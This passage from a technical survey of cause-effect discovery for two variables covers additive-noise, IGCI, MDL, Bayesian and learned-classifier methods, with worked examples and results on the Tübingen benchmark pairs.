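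A calculation for the uniform case shows why the direction is hard to find when the noise is much narrower or much wider than the cause. If the noise is a tenth as wide as the cause, X is within 0.1 of Y, and the backward residuals have a constant spread except near the ends of the range, where only about 10% of the observations lie. If the noise is ten times as wide, Y is almost entirely noise. For 90% of the observations, Y provides no information about X, so the evidence again comes from the 10% at the ends.

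The methods tolerated noise better when the relationship was curved. When Kap and colleagues replaced X with X³, several of the entropy measures stayed above 90% accuracy at every noise level. But the team fitted these data with a transformation suited to the cubic curve, and a user with real data would not usually know which transformation to choose.

Measurement error causes a different kind of failure, which more data cannot fix. Mooij and colleagues assume that their data contain no measurement error. Suppose that Y = X + E, but an instrument records X as X + M, where M is an independent error. The true value of X is then, in effect, a hidden common cause of the two recorded columns. If M and E have the same distribution, the columns X + M and X + E are statistically interchangeable, and no method can find the direction. If E is zero, so that X determines Y exactly, the recorded cause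 equals Y + M. The data then fit an additive noise model from Y to the recorded X, and the algorithm will usually choose the wrong direction.

### Allowing an undecided result

The algorithm of Mooij and colleagues always picks a direction, barring an exact tie, whereas the original procedure of Hoyer and colleagues tested each direction separately and could accept one, both or neither. Hoyer and colleagues tried it on eruptions of Old Faithful, a geyser in Yellowstone National Park. The model in which the length of an eruption determines the wait until the next one had a p-value of 0.5, meaning that if the residuals were independent of the input, a dependence at least as strong as the observed one would occur about half the time. The reverse model had a p-value of about 4 in a billion, so they rejected it. When they instead paired each wait with the length of the eruption that followed it,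 the tests rejected both directions. An algorithm that always picks a direction would not have revealed that neither model fit.

Testing each direction separately, however, requires a threshold for how much dependence to tolerate. Mooij and colleagues point out that errors in the fitted curve make the residuals slightly dependent on the input even in the causal direction, so a standard threshold may be too strict. They knew of no theory for choosing a better one. Comparing the two directions requires no threshold, but it assumes that exactly one of them fits.

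Erosheva and two co-authors address this with a test by Sen and Sen that jointly checks the independence of the residuals and the shape of the fitted function, and accounts for the residuals being estimates. Besides their linear simulations, they generated data from a post-nonlinear model whose inner function was a logarithm and whose outer function was a hyperbolic tangent, which flattens out at both ends. When they fitted the right functions, the tests chose the right direction in all 100 data sets. When they replaced either function, or both, with a straight line, the tests rejected both directions every time, which indicates a wrong model. These results are encouraging, but Sen and Sen designed their test for additive noise, and nobody has proved that it works for post-nonlinear models.

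An undecided result is safe but unhelpful, and with enough data a strict test will reject almost any simple model. The same three researchers, Prakash, Xia and Erosheva (2026), therefore proposed a method that tolerates a somewhat wrong model in *Causal Discovery via Statistical Power (CDSP)*. When someone fits straight lines to curved data, the model has the wrong shape in both directions. The true noise is still independent of the input in the causal direction, but it depends on the input in the backward direction. They assume that the backward model therefore fails the test by a wider margin. DirectLiNGAM compares the raw amounts of dependence in the two directions. Before comparing them, CDSP subtracts the rejection threshold from each amount and then divides by how much that amount varies between resampled data sets.

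They simulated data in which X caused Y and the relationship followed a power curve. An exponent of 1 gives a straight line, and higher exponents give stronger curves. Each setting had 100 data sets of 3,000 observations, and both methods fitted straight lines. The last column shows how the separate tests performed in similar simulations by the same researchers, who ran them for only three of the exponents:

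| Exponent | DirectLiNGAM | CDSP | Separate tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 100 right | 100 right | 100 right |
| **1.2** | 100 right | 100 right | – |
| **1.25** | 0 right | 100 right | – |
| **1.3** | 0 right | 100 right | – |
| **1.4** | 0 right | 88 right | – |
| **1.5** | 0 right | 57 right | 100 undecided |
| **3** | 0 right | 0 right | 100 undecided |

DirectLiNGAM went from always right to always wrong as the exponent rose from 1.2 to 1.25, a difference that would be hard to see on a scatter plot. CDSP handled more curvature, and tripling the sample size raised its score from 88 to 94 at an exponent of 1.4 and from 57 to 65 at 1.5. But at an exponent of 3, its central assumption was false, and it gave the wrong direction every time. Prakash and colleagues reply that a curve this strong is easy to spot by eye. That is reasonable for two variables, but it means CDSP still depends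 on someone checking the plot first.

CDSP also reports the share of resampled data sets that favour its chosen direction. As with DirectLiNGAM, a stable choice can still be wrong. Both papers' real examples include a year of daily temperatures and ozone levels from Switzerland, where temperature is the presumed cause. The separate tests rejected both directions. CDSP correctly chose temperature, but with a share of only 63%, which the CDSP paper classes as weak support. Schkoda and Drton had found that a linear model could fit these data if it included a hidden confounder. If there is one, neither method's assumptions hold, and CDSP's correct answer is weak evidence that it works on data of this kind.

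## How do methods based on information and complexity find the direction?

Additive-noise methods rely on the residuals, so they fail when there is no noise. If Y is an exact, invertible function of X, a perfect fit exists in both directions and all the residuals are zero. But if the principle of independent mechanisms holds, the direction may still be detectable in other ways. The shape of the function may match the distribution of one variable but not the other, or the data may be easier to describe in one direction.

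### Functions without noise

Povilas Daniušis and colleagues introduced information-geometric causal inference (IGCI) in 2010 for exact, invertible functions. Mooij and colleagues explain its simplest version, in which both variables range from 0 to 1 and f rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If X is the cause, its density p(x) should contain no information about f. IGCI takes this to mean that p(x) is uncorrelated with the logarithm of the slope of f:

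∫ ln f′(x) p(x) dx = ∫ ln f′(x) dx

The left side averages the log slope of f over the actual values of X, and the right side averages it over evenly spread values. The two averages are equal if X is no more common where f is steep than where it is flat.

Where f is flat, it squeezes a wide range of X into a narrow range of Y, so the values of Y pile up there. The inverse function is steep in exactly those places, so the density of Y is correlated with the slope of the inverse. The argument has three steps:

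1. The slope of f averages 1, because f rises from 0 to 1. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, so the right side of the equation is at most ln 1 = 0. It is exactly 0 only if f is a straight line.
2. If X is the cause, the left side equals the right side, so it is also at most 0. This is the IGCI score.
3. The slope of the inverse is 1/f′(x), so its average log over the actual values of Y is the same score with the opposite sign, which is at least 0. By step 1, its average over evenly spread values of Y is at most 0. The two averages therefore differ unless f is a straight line.

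For example, let X be uniform and Y = X². Half of the values of Y are then below 0.25. The slope of f is 2x, so the score is:

∫ ln(2x) dx = ln 2 − 1 ≈ −0.307

The score is negative, so IGCI chooses X as the cause. In the reverse direction, the average log slope is 0.307 over the actual values of Y but −0.193 over evenly spread values, so the equation does not hold.

The score also equals the entropy of Y minus the entropy of X. A uniform variable on this range has an entropy of 0, the highest possible, and the entropy of Y is −0.307. IGCI therefore treats the more evenly spread variable as the cause. The mechanism usually adds unevenness, as an uneven wall does to the particles that bounce off it.

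IGCI cannot infer a direction from a straight line, because rescaling both variables to run from 0 to 1 makes them identical. The result also depends on a reference distribution, which defines what counts as "evenly spread". Suppose X is Gaussian and Y is the percentile rank of X, so Y is uniform. With a uniform reference, IGCI rescales both variables to the same range and infers that Y is the cause. With a Gaussian reference, it rescales them to the same variance and infers that X is the cause, because a Gaussian has the highest entropy for a given variance. Mooij and colleagues compare choosing a reference to choosing a kernel, and say that the inference problem is not well defined without one.

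Sorting the observations by X and averaging the log slopes between neighbours gives an estimate of the score. Five evenly spaced points on the curve Y = X² give −0.22, fairly close to the exact value. Noise makes this estimate unreliable because points with similar values of X can have quite different values of Y. Mooij and colleagues therefore consider IGCI most suitable for strongly curved relationships with little noise. IGCI also gives the wrong answer for the light-sensitive cell that uses all its levels of response equally often, because the response is more evenly spread than the light.

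### Comparing regression errors

When there is little noise, the size of the prediction errors can reveal the direction. In *Analysis of cause-effect inference by comparing regression errors*, Blöbaum, Janzing and colleagues (2018) rescale both variables to run from 0 to 1, use regression to predict each from the other, and choose the direction with the smaller mean squared error. Unlike additive-noise methods, this approach allows the noise to depend on the cause.

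Suppose f(x) = (x + x²)/2, X is uniform on [0, 1], and the noise has the same small variance everywhere. Dividing an error in Y by the slope of f gives the corresponding error in X. The slope rises from 0.5 at x = 0 to 1.5 at x = 1, so the squared error is multiplied by 4 near x = 0 and by 4/9 near x = 1. The average of 1/slope² is 4/3, so the mean squared error is a third larger in the backward direction than in the forward direction.

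Blöbaum and colleagues proved that, as the noise shrinks to zero, the backward error is at least as large as the forward error under certain conditions, mainly that the slope is uncorrelated with the product of the cause's density and the noise variance. In this example, giving X the density 2x concentrates it where the curve is steep. The backward error then falls to 0.86 times the forward error, and the method chooses the wrong direction.

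### Minimum description length

The algorithmic postulate favours the direction with the shorter total description, and the minimum description length principle (MDL) makes this length computable by restricting the models to a chosen family. The total is the number of bits needed to describe a model plus the number needed to describe the data with that model's help. A more complex model takes more bits to describe but may reduce the number needed for the data.

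We can apply this to 1,000 cases from the toy table. An ideal code uses log₂(1/p) bits for a value with probability p, and a common rule allows about 5 bits for each parameter at this sample size. Suppose the code can use a single error rate when it is the same for both values of the first variable:

| | X first | Y first |
|---|---|---|
| **Model** | 2 numbers, 10 bits | 3 numbers, 15 bits |
| **First column of data** | 881 bits | 925 bits |
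| **Second column, given the first** | 469 bits | 425 bits |
| **Total** | 1,360 bits | 1,365 bits |

The data take 1,350 bits to encode in either direction, because both models describe the same joint distribution. The reverse model is longer only by the 5 bits for its extra parameter. Using a single error rate in the reverse direction would save those 5 bits but add about 44 bits to the encoded data.

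A carelessly designed code can erase this small difference. When Y comes first, the recipient can calculate from the Y column that about 34% of its values are 1. Combined with the 10% error rate, this determines both probabilities in P(X given Y). If the code uses this, the reverse model needs only two numbers and the two directions tie.

Marx and Vreeken proved that the difference survives, on average, if the code describes each distribution separately and without using the data. In that case, the average total length is:

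K(P(X)) + K(P(Y given X)) + H(X,Y)

H(X,Y) is the entropy of the joint distribution, and the equation holds up to a constant. The totals for both directions include this entropy, so the comparison depends only on the complexity of the distributions, as the postulate requires. The proof covers variables with finitely many values. An individual sample can still be misleading.

This guarantee no longer holds if the code uses the first column to help describe the conditional distribution. The first column doesn't help in the causal direction, because it contains no information about the mechanism, but it may help enough in the reverse direction to remove the difference.

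### SLOPE

Four years before publishing this proof, Marx and Vreeken (2017), in *Telling Cause from Effect using MDL-based Local and Global Regression*, introduced SLOPE, an MDL method for numerical data. It works as follows:

1. Rescale both variables to the same range. Find the resolution of each, which is the smallest gap between two different values.
2. Fit Y as a linear, quadratic, cubic, exponential or reciprocal function of X. Count the bits needed to specify the type of function and its parameters.
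3. Count the bits needed for the residuals, assuming that they are Gaussian. Halving their typical size saves one bit per observation.
4. If a value of X occurs more than once, sort the corresponding values of Y, space them evenly along a line and fit a local function to them. Keep this function only if it shortens the total description. All local functions must be of the same type.
5. Repeat the process with X and Y swapped, and choose the direction with the shorter total.

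SLOPE describes the supposed cause as if all its values were equally likely at the given resolution. The bits that depend on the two resolutions have the same total in both directions, so they don't affect the choice of direction. In effect, SLOPE compares regression errors on a logarithmic scale and adds a penalty for complicated functions.

Marx and Vreeken also provide a significance test. If a model generated the data, the probability that another model describes the data in at least k fewer bits is at most 2⁻ᵏ. SLOPE sets k to half the difference in description length between the two directions, so a difference of 20 bits gives a p-value of about 0.001. A low p-value does not show that the direction with the shorter description is the causal one.

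SLOPE was 82.4% accurate on 98 Tübingen pairs, weighted as the database specifies. Without the local functions, it was 72.1% accurate.

### Describing the cause

Brogueira and Figueiredo (2026) argue that existing MDL methods neglect the description of the cause. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a method gives "X causes Y" a higher score for a random pair where X causes Y than for a random pair where Y causes X. Guessing gives 50%. On the Tübingen pairs, SLOPE scored 80.5%, but 53.7% when they used only the part of its code that describes each variable on its own.

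RDMDL draws on rate-distortion theory, which studies how many bits are needed to record a variable with a limited amount of error. If the allowed error is too small, the code records random details of the sample, and if it is too large, the code loses the shape of the distribution. RDMDL chooses the error using a standard rule for the width of histogram bins. It then measures how quickly the entropy of the binned data grows as the bins get narrower. For a smooth distribution, halving the width adds about one bit per value, while for a variable with only a few possible values it eventually adds nothing. RDMDL describes the mechanism much as SLOPE does, but without local functions.

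Brogueira and Figueiredo tested both methods on the Tübingen pairs:

| | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **RDMDL, default bin rule** | 82.0% | 71.9% |
| **RDMDL, three other bin rules** | 74.7–76.3% | 67.4–68.0% |
| **SLOPE** | 80.5% | 73.3% |

RDMDL is therefore competitive with SLOPE, but its small lead in AUROC depends on the bin rule. SLOPE's accuracy was also well below the 82.4% that Marx and Vreeken had reported.

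Brogueira and Figueiredo's breakdown of the decisions shows that, with the default rule, the description of the cause alone would have given an accuracy of 75.0%, so adding the description of the mechanism made the result slightly worse. One possible reason is that causes in the Tübingen data tend to have fewer distinct values than effects, which makes them easier to describe. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the description of the cause alone still had an AUROC of 73% on pairs where both variables had many distinct values.

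On some simulated data, RDMDL and SLOPE were almost always wrong. In one set with multiplicative noise, RDMDL had an AUROC of 0.9% and SLOPE 1.1%, while two other MDL methods scored 100%. So the data contained evidence of the direction, but the description that RDMDL and SLOPE measured as simpler was almost always the one for the wrong direction.

### Compression across environments

The advantage of the causal direction can be much larger when the data come from several environments. Suppose ten environments have different values of P(X = 1) but share the toy example's copying mechanism. Describing X first takes 12 numbers, ten for P(X = 1) and two for P(Y given X). Describing Y first takes 30 numbers, ten for P(Y = 1) and 20 for P(X given Y).

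In *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression*, Wendong, Buchholz and Schölkopf (2025) analyze particular coding schemes for systems in which a variable depends on only some of the others. They prove that as the number of variables or their precision grows, separate tables of conditional probabilities become far shorter than one table for the joint distribution.

The second result shows when reusing mechanisms saves bits. Suppose a program has to choose a mechanism for each of ten positions from a list of 20. Choosing separately for each position takes about 43 bits. If the program needs only two mechanisms, it can name those two and specify where each one goes, which takes about 19 bits. Wendong and colleagues proved that reuse gives a shorter code whenever the number of different mechanisms is small enough compared with the square root of the list's length.

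These results don't show that compression finds the true causal direction. Under Wendong and colleagues' definition of "algorithmic causality," X algorithmically causes Y if the program that compression selects uses P(Y given X) and not P(X given Y). They say that this definition concerns correlations, not interventions, and that its advantage vanishes with unlimited data because program length no longer matters. With little data, compression can also oversimplify. In a simulation with five environments and ten observations from each, the shortest description used fewer mechanisms than the process that generated the data.

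Wendong and colleagues suggest that training a large language model on text from many contexts may force it to learn reusable mechanisms. Whether language models do this is an open question.

### Entropic causal inference

Murat Kocaoglu and colleagues measure the complexity of a mechanism by how much randomness it needs. For variables with finitely many values, their method considers each direction and looks for the lowest-entropy noise variable that is independent of the cause and could combine with it to produce the effect. The method then chooses the direction in which the cause and the noise have the smaller total entropy.

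In the toy example, the forward noise determines only whether the copy is flipped, so its entropy is 0.47 bits. Adding the entropy of X gives 1.35 bits. In the reverse direction, the noise needs three possible values: X copies Y with probability 0.79, is 0 regardless of Y with probability 0.16, and is the opposite of Y with probability 0.05. This noise has an entropy of 0.89 bits, and adding the entropy of Y gives 1.82 bits. The forward total is lower, so the method infers that X is the cause.

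This approach assumes that real mechanisms need little randomness, which may be false if many small, unrelated influences affect the outcome. If Y were the cause and the three-valued noise had produced X, the method would still choose X as the cause.

### Bayesian model selection

A Bayesian approach makes its assumptions explicit by assigning prior probabilities to different causes and mechanisms. In *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection*, Dhir, Power and van der Wilk (2023) place independent priors on P(cause) and P(effect given cause) in each direction, in line with the principle of independent mechanisms. They then compare the marginal likelihoods of the two directions, where a marginal likelihood is the probability of the data averaged over all the distributions that the priors allow.

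Comparing marginal likelihoods can favour one direction even if the models for both directions can fit every possible distribution. Independent priors for P(X) and P(Y given X) imply priors for P(Y) and P(X given Y), but these are usually dependent. Dhir and colleagues proved that two equally flexible models can give the same marginal likelihood for every data set only if the implied priors are independent too.

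The strength of the evidence depends heavily on the priors. Suppose we have 1,000 cases in the same proportions as the toy table, and we treat all values of P(cause = 1) and of the two conditional probabilities as equally likely beforehand. The marginal likelihoods then favour X as the cause by only 1.07 to 1, a probability of about 52%. More data in the same proportions would barely change this. If we instead assume that the error rate is the same for both values of the cause, the odds in favour of X exceed a trillion to one.

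If the priors are correct, Dhir and colleagues show that the probability of choosing the wrong direction is:

P(error) = ½ × (1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the data distributions that the two directions predict. It is 0 if the predictions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. A distance of 0.9, for example, gives a 5% chance of error. Restricted models can bring the distance to 1 with unlimited data, but flexible models may leave some overlap. Dhir and colleagues accept the resulting risk of error because a restricted model may not fit real data.

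Their own model generates data by passing random inputs through random smooth functions, so it can represent many shapes of distribution and kinds of noise. On 100 data sets simulated from the model, the estimated error was about zero. Ten methods, including the model, were also compared on five benchmarks that the model had not generated. It had the highest AUROC on four of them, including 78.3% on the Tübingen pairs. An additive-noise method did slightly better on the fifth, which contained additive noise. Brogueira and Figueiredo excluded the model from their comparison because, they say, it trains on the data used to evaluate it.

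The near-zero error rate applies only if real causes and mechanisms resemble draws from the priors. Dhir and colleagues proved that the true error rate stays close to the estimate if the predicted data distributions are close to the real ones. But for real cause-effect pairs, nobody knows how close the two distributions are.

Bayesian model selection cannot find the direction in the linear Gaussian case if both variables have been rescaled to the same mean and variance. With the same priors in each direction, the marginal likelihoods are always equal, so the probability of each direction stays at 50% however much data there is. Without rescaling, most priors would favour one direction, but a change of units could reverse the result.

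## Can a classifier learn to recognise causal direction from examples?

Each method described so far turns an assumption about how causes differ from effects into a test. Another approach is to collect many pairs of variables whose causal direction is known and train a classifier to tell the two directions apart. Each data set is then one example, so the 349 weather stations together form a single example with the label "the first column causes the second". Swapping the columns gives another example with the opposite label. Unlike language models, which can use the names of the variables, these classifiers use only the numbers.

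A classifier may need thousands of examples, but there are only 108 Tübingen pairs. Most training pairs therefore come from a generator, a program that simulates causes, mechanisms and effects. The choice of generator largely determines which pairs the classifier gets right.

### The cause-effect pairs competitions

*Cause Effect Pairs in Machine Learning* (Guyon, Statnikov and Batu, 2019) describes the competition that made this approach popular. It ran in 2013 on Kaggle, a data science contest website, and mixed artificial pairs with real ones from fields such as ecology, medicine and climatology. Each pair had one of four labels: X causes Y, Y causes X, a common cause affects both, or the two are independent. This is harder than the simplified cause-effect problem, which allows only the first two.

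Each entrant's program had to give every pair a causation coefficient, a number meant to be large and positive if X causes Y, large and negative if Y causes X, and close to zero otherwise. The score was the average of two AUROCs, one for separating "X causes Y" pairs from the rest and one for separating "Y causes X" pairs from the rest. Random guessing gives a score of 0.5.

The winning team, ProtoML, scored 0.820 on 4,050 test pairs. Its program fitted many kinds of models to each pair, measured the quality of each fit in many ways, and passed about 9,000 of these measurements, or features, to a classifier. The runner-up, Jarfo, scored 0.811 with a much faster program. About 85% of entrants used the same type of classifier, an ensemble of decision trees, and put most of their effort into designing features.

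All of the top 20 teams did better on artificial pairs than on real ones. ProtoML, for example, scored 0.84 on artificial pairs and 0.70 on real ones.

Guyon and colleagues also examined what Jarfo's program had learned. On numerical pairs with many observations and little noise, three features worked almost as well as the full set. The most informative measured how much the shape of P(Y given X) changes with X, much as additive-noise methods do. The other two compared the entropies of X and Y, as IGCI does. The organisers think entropy worked well because most of the functions that generated the artificial pairs were invertible. If so, the classifier had partly learned a property of the artificial pairs that may not hold for real causes.

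A second competition, in 2014, rewarded speed. Jarfo's program again had the highest score, 0.826, but took 32 minutes. Lopez-Paz, Muandet and Recht won the prize for the fastest code with a program, described in *The Randomized Causation Coefficient* (2014), that took about five minutes. It scored only 0.72, but it used no hand-designed features.

### Turning a distribution into a list of numbers

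A classifier needs inputs of a fixed length, while data sets differ in size. Lopez-Paz, Muandet and colleagues (2015), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Cause-Effect Inference*, solve this by representing each data set by its averages. They draw random numbers w₁, w₂ and b, and calculate:

feature = average of cos(w₁x + w₂y + b) over all observations (x, y)

They repeat this with 1,000 random waves for X and Y together, 1,000 for X alone and 1,000 for Y alone, which turns each data set into a list of 3,000 numbers. The list approximates a kernel mean embedding, which represents a distribution by the average of a kernel over its values. With a Gaussian kernel, no two distributions have the same embedding, so the exact embedding loses no information about the distribution.

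The averages of three well-chosen waves determine all four cells of the toy table. The average of cos(πx) is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, because the wave is 1 when X = 0 and −1 when X = 1. The average of cos(πy) is 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32. The average of cos(πx + πy) is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, because this wave is 1 when X and Y agree and −1 when they differ.

The three numbers also contain the evidence about direction. The number for Y is the product of the other two (0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32), as it always is when Y copies X with the same error rate for both values of X. A classifier trained on thousands of such tables could learn this rule without anyone specifying an additive-noise model.

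Lopez-Paz and colleagues also proved a guarantee. They imagine a "Mother distribution" that produces joint distributions together with their labels, and assume that it produces both the training pairs and the test pairs. With n training data sets of m observations each, the guarantee typically takes this form, with high probability:

excess error ≤ A/√n + B × √(log n / m)

The excess error is how much worse the trained classifier does than the best classifier of its type. The constants A and B do not depend on n or m. The bound shrinks to zero as n and m grow, provided m grows faster than log n.

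However, even the best classifier may do no better than chance. This happens if the Mother distribution produces linear Gaussian pairs, because each joint distribution is then equally likely to have either label. The guarantee also doesn't apply to test pairs from a different source, and nobody knows the Mother distribution of real causes and effects.

To test the method on the Tübingen pairs, the researchers therefore had to build a Mother distribution. Their generator draws the cause from a random mixture of Gaussians, then applies a random smooth function and adds Gaussian noise to produce the effect. They adjusted its settings until the simulated data resembled the Tübingen data, without using the known directions. After training on 10,000 simulated pairs, each in both orders, the classifier was right on 81.6% of 82 Tübingen pairs.

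One hope for learning from data was that it would greatly reduce the need to work out in advance when a direction is identifiable. But the training examples come from an additive noise model, so the classifier relies on much the same assumption as the methods it was supposed to improve on. The theory also does not fully cover the 81.6% result, which came from a random forest that does not meet the conditions of the proof. A support vector machine, which does meet them, reached 77.2%.

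One clear advantage of the approach is that adding a label extends it to new questions. On the competition data, the classifier distinguished direct causation from a hidden common cause with 80% accuracy, whereas most earlier methods assume there is no hidden common cause. Lopez-Paz later developed a neural-network version, the Neural Causation Coefficient, in *From Dependence to Causation* (2016).

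### SynthNN

Brogueira and Figueiredo designed a more varied generator and used it to train a neural network, SynthNN. The generator follows their view that real data are exchangeable, with an unknown mechanism in place of the unknown urn. It creates each data set as follows:

1. Choose the mechanism's type from eight families of functions: linear, piecewise linear, exponential, logarithmic, inversely proportional, polynomial, power law, and a randomly wandering curve. Then draw the function's parameters.
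2. Choose a uniform, Gaussian or Rayleigh (skewed) distribution for the cause, and another of the three for a hidden variable that also influences the effect. These choices and the mechanism stay fixed for the whole data set.
3. For each observation, draw a value of the cause and a value of the hidden variable, and compute the effect from both.
4. Add a very small measurement error to each variable and rescale both to run from 0 to 1.

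The hidden variable acts inside the function, so its influence need not be additive. In the power-law family, for example, the effect is Xᵃ, where the hidden variable sets the exponent a. If a ranges from 1 to 3, the effect ranges from 0.13 to 0.5 when X = 0.5, but only from 0.73 to 0.9 when X = 0.9. Brogueira and Figueiredo made the functions monotonic in the hidden variable, so for a given value of the cause, raising the hidden variable moves the effect in only one direction. They defend this assumption with examples such as height, where someone with "taller" genes tends to be taller at every age. The generator produces no categorical variables, although the Tübingen pairs include some.

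The two distributions and the function family can combine in 72 ways. The researchers chose how often each combination appeared so that nine existing methods scored about as well on the synthetic pairs as on the Tübingen pairs. This tuned the training data to the benchmark and indirectly used the benchmark's known directions, because the nine scores depend on those directions.

Judging the synthetic data by the same nine scores used to set the weights would be circular, so the researchers left out one method at a time, set the weights using the other eight, and compared the omitted method's scores on the two collections. The average gap in AUROC was about 8 points, compared with 5 when all nine methods were used. The closest of four older synthetic collections had a gap of 11 points.

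This supports the claim that the synthetic pairs are realistic, but SynthNN's own score still depends on the benchmark. The researchers also used SynthNN's results to choose how strongly to discourage uneven weights. Nine scores are too few to work out the directions of a hundred pairs, so SynthNN's advantage is probably small, but it may do somewhat worse on new pairs.

Brogueira and Figueiredo tried four ways of presenting the data to a neural network: as one long list of numbers, as separate points whose features the network pools, as a graph that links neighbouring points, and as a picture of the scatter plot. The pictures clearly worked best, but they did not test why. A picture's fixed size, however many observations there are, can't be the whole explanation, because pooling the points' features also gives a fixed size.

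Each picture has 50 by 50 pixels, and a pixel is lit if at least one observation falls in it. The picture therefore shows where the points lie, but not how many fall in each pixel. The toy table would produce a picture with four lit corners, whatever the probabilities, and swapping the axes would not change it. SynthNN could not find the direction from that picture, even though three averages are enough to reveal it.

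For each test pair, SynthNN takes two pictures as input, one for each order of the variables. In each picture, it estimates the probability that the variable on the horizontal axis is the cause. The score is the difference between the two estimates divided by their sum. If the estimates are 0.8 and 0.3, for instance, the score is 0.5 / 1.1 = 0.45 in favour of the first order.

On the Tübingen pairs, SynthNN's average AUROC was 71.4% and its average accuracy 67.0%, in the middle of the range of the nine existing methods. The results varied considerably with the network's random starting weights. In 2017, Singh and colleagues trained a similar network on the Tübingen pairs themselves and reached an AUROC of 76.9% and an accuracy of 73.3%. Brogueira and Figueiredo treat these figures as the upper limit for this type of network and conclude that most of SynthNN's errors come from the network,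 not the synthetic data. But that limit may be low because there are so few Tübingen pairs to learn from, in which case a better generator might still help.

### Inherited assumptions

Montagna, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying amortized causal discovery with transformers*, tested directly how much a classifier depends on its generator. They used CSIvA, a transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) that reads a data set and outputs a causal graph. They trained separate copies, each on 15,000 simulated data sets of 1,500 observations, and varied the kind of mechanism and noise. Each copy then had to find the direction in new simulated pairs:

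| Training data | Test data | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| **One type of mechanism** | The same type | Close to 0% in most cases |
| **One type of mechanism** | A different type | About 50% |
| **A mixture of types** | Linear or nonlinear additive | About 20% |
| **Linear and nonlinear, Gaussian noise** | Linear Gaussian | About 50% |
| **Linear Gaussian only** | Other types | About 50% |

The types of causal mechanism were linear, nonlinear with additive noise, and post-nonlinear. A network that almost always found the causal direction for one type did no better than guessing on another. Changing the noise distribution also often made the results worse, and it was hard to predict when.

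Another experiment used the Gumbel example of Hoyer and colleagues, which fits both a linear model from X to Y and a curved one from Y to X. A network trained only on the linear model learned to output "X causes Y", while one trained only on the curved model learned to output "Y causes X". The data had the same distribution in both cases, so the outputs differed only because the generators supplied different labels. A network trained equally on both did no better than chance.

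Montagna and colleagues interpret the training data as a prior over causal models. With enough training, and if the generator's pairs are typical of real-world pairs, the network's output approximates the probability of each direction given the data. Dhir and colleagues calculate something close to this with Bayesian model selection, but they write their assumptions as an explicit formula. The network's assumptions come from the generator, and a user can't read them off the trained network.

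The obvious remedy is to train on more kinds of data. Mixing types can create ambiguous cases like the Gumbel example, but the researchers proved that these are extremely rare, even when all three types are allowed. Mixing noise distributions cut the error rate to below 10% in most cases. When the mixed network received as much data of each type as the specialised networks had, it performed about as well as each of them did on its own type. This is useful because someone with an unfamiliar data set would not know which of the three specialised networks to trust.

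The mixed network also did at least as well as DirectLiNGAM and three other established methods on 102 Tübingen pairs, though the researchers advise caution about this result. DirectLiNGAM works only for linear mechanisms but allows almost any non-Gaussian noise. A trained network can handle several kinds of mechanisms, but its training examples can't include every possible noise distribution.

Newer pretrained models, such as *Arrow* and *CauScale* (both 2026), are designed for tables with many variables. *TabCausal* (2026) pretrains across several environments, which can supply extra evidence about direction. But when a model learns from simulated causes and effects, a larger network or more training data of the same kind will not correct a wrong assumption in the simulator.

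## How well do the methods work on real data?

To test a method on real data, researchers need pairs of variables whose causal direction they already know. The standard collection is the Tübingen pairs, which grew out of eight data sets for a 2008 competition. When Mooij and colleagues described it in detail in 2016, it had 100 pairs from 37 data sets in fields such as meteorology, biology, medicine and economics. It now has 108 pairs.

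### Where the labels come from

The labels are based on background knowledge. For each pair, Mooij and colleagues explained where the data came from and argued for the direction they believed to be true. The Max Planck Institute, which hosts the database, does not guarantee that every label is correct.

Many labels are hard to doubt, such as the label that age affects height and not the reverse. Other pairs are more debatable. Brogueira and Figueiredo mention the horsepower and fuel consumption of cars, where horsepower counts as the cause because powerful engines burn more fuel. But a heavy car needs a powerful engine and would burn more fuel anyway, so weight is a confounder. A manufacturer may also choose a weaker engine to meet a fuel target. Another of their examples is the size and monthly rent of apartments. Adding a room would raise the rent, so size is a cause, but location affects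 both, since city-centre apartments tend to be small and expensive. The labels in both examples are probably right, even though the pairs probably violate the assumption of no confounding.

Brogueira and Figueiredo also classify about 15% of the collection as time series, which do not consist of independent draws.

Some pairs are near-duplicates. The abalone data, for instance, pair a snail's age with its whole, shucked, viscera and shell weights. These four measurements are strongly correlated, so a method that gets one pair right will probably get all four right. Mooij and colleagues therefore weighted the pairs from each data set equally, so that together they count as one pair. Weighted this way, the 100 pairs count as 37.

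### The 2016 comparison

Mooij and colleagues tested 37 variants of additive-noise methods and IGCI on the 95 pairs in which both variables are single numbers, and on four simulated collections. One simulated collection had little noise, another was nearly Gaussian, and a third had a hidden confounder that typically influenced X and Y about as strongly as X influenced Y.

They also ran every method on four versions of the real data. The first was unchanged. In the second, they rounded the variable with more distinct values until both variables had the same number. In the third, they did the opposite, using random noise to fill the gaps that rounding had left. In the fourth, they added noise about a billionth as large as each variable's standard deviation.

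The original additive-noise method of Hoyer and colleagues had an accuracy of 63 ± 10% on the real pairs and an AUROC of 0.74 ± 0.05. All the variants that measured dependence with HSIC scored between 63% and 85% across the real and simulated collections, and the perturbations made little difference. This is encouraging because the simulated data violated the method's assumptions in several ways. One variant that used entropy instead of HSIC had a higher accuracy (69 ± 10%) and a lower AUROC (0.68 ± 0.06), but neither difference was statistically significant.

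IGCI was much less stable. Its original versions beat chance on the unchanged real pairs, but by less than in earlier evaluations, which reported accuracies of around 80% on fewer pairs. With a uniform reference distribution, adding tiny noise reduced their accuracy to chance and their AUROC below chance. With a Gaussian reference, some perturbations pushed both measures below chance. Other versions of IGCI were more stable.

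Mooij and colleagues had no good explanation for this, but repeated values are probably part of the reason. One of the original versions estimates how evenly a variable is spread from the logarithms of the gaps between neighbouring values, and it ignores repeated values. Suppose the cause is age in whole years. Only the one-year gaps count, so the ages look almost perfectly even, and IGCI usually chooses age as the cause. It gets the right answer only because the ages are rounded. Once the tiny noise is added, two people of the same age differ by roughly a billionth of a standard deviation, and the base-2 logarithm of a billionth is about −30. These gaps dominate the average, so the ages look extremely uneven and IGCI chooses the other variable. Causes in the Tübingen data tend to have fewer distinct values than effects, so this flaw would raise IGCI's accuracy on the original data and lower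 it on the perturbed data.

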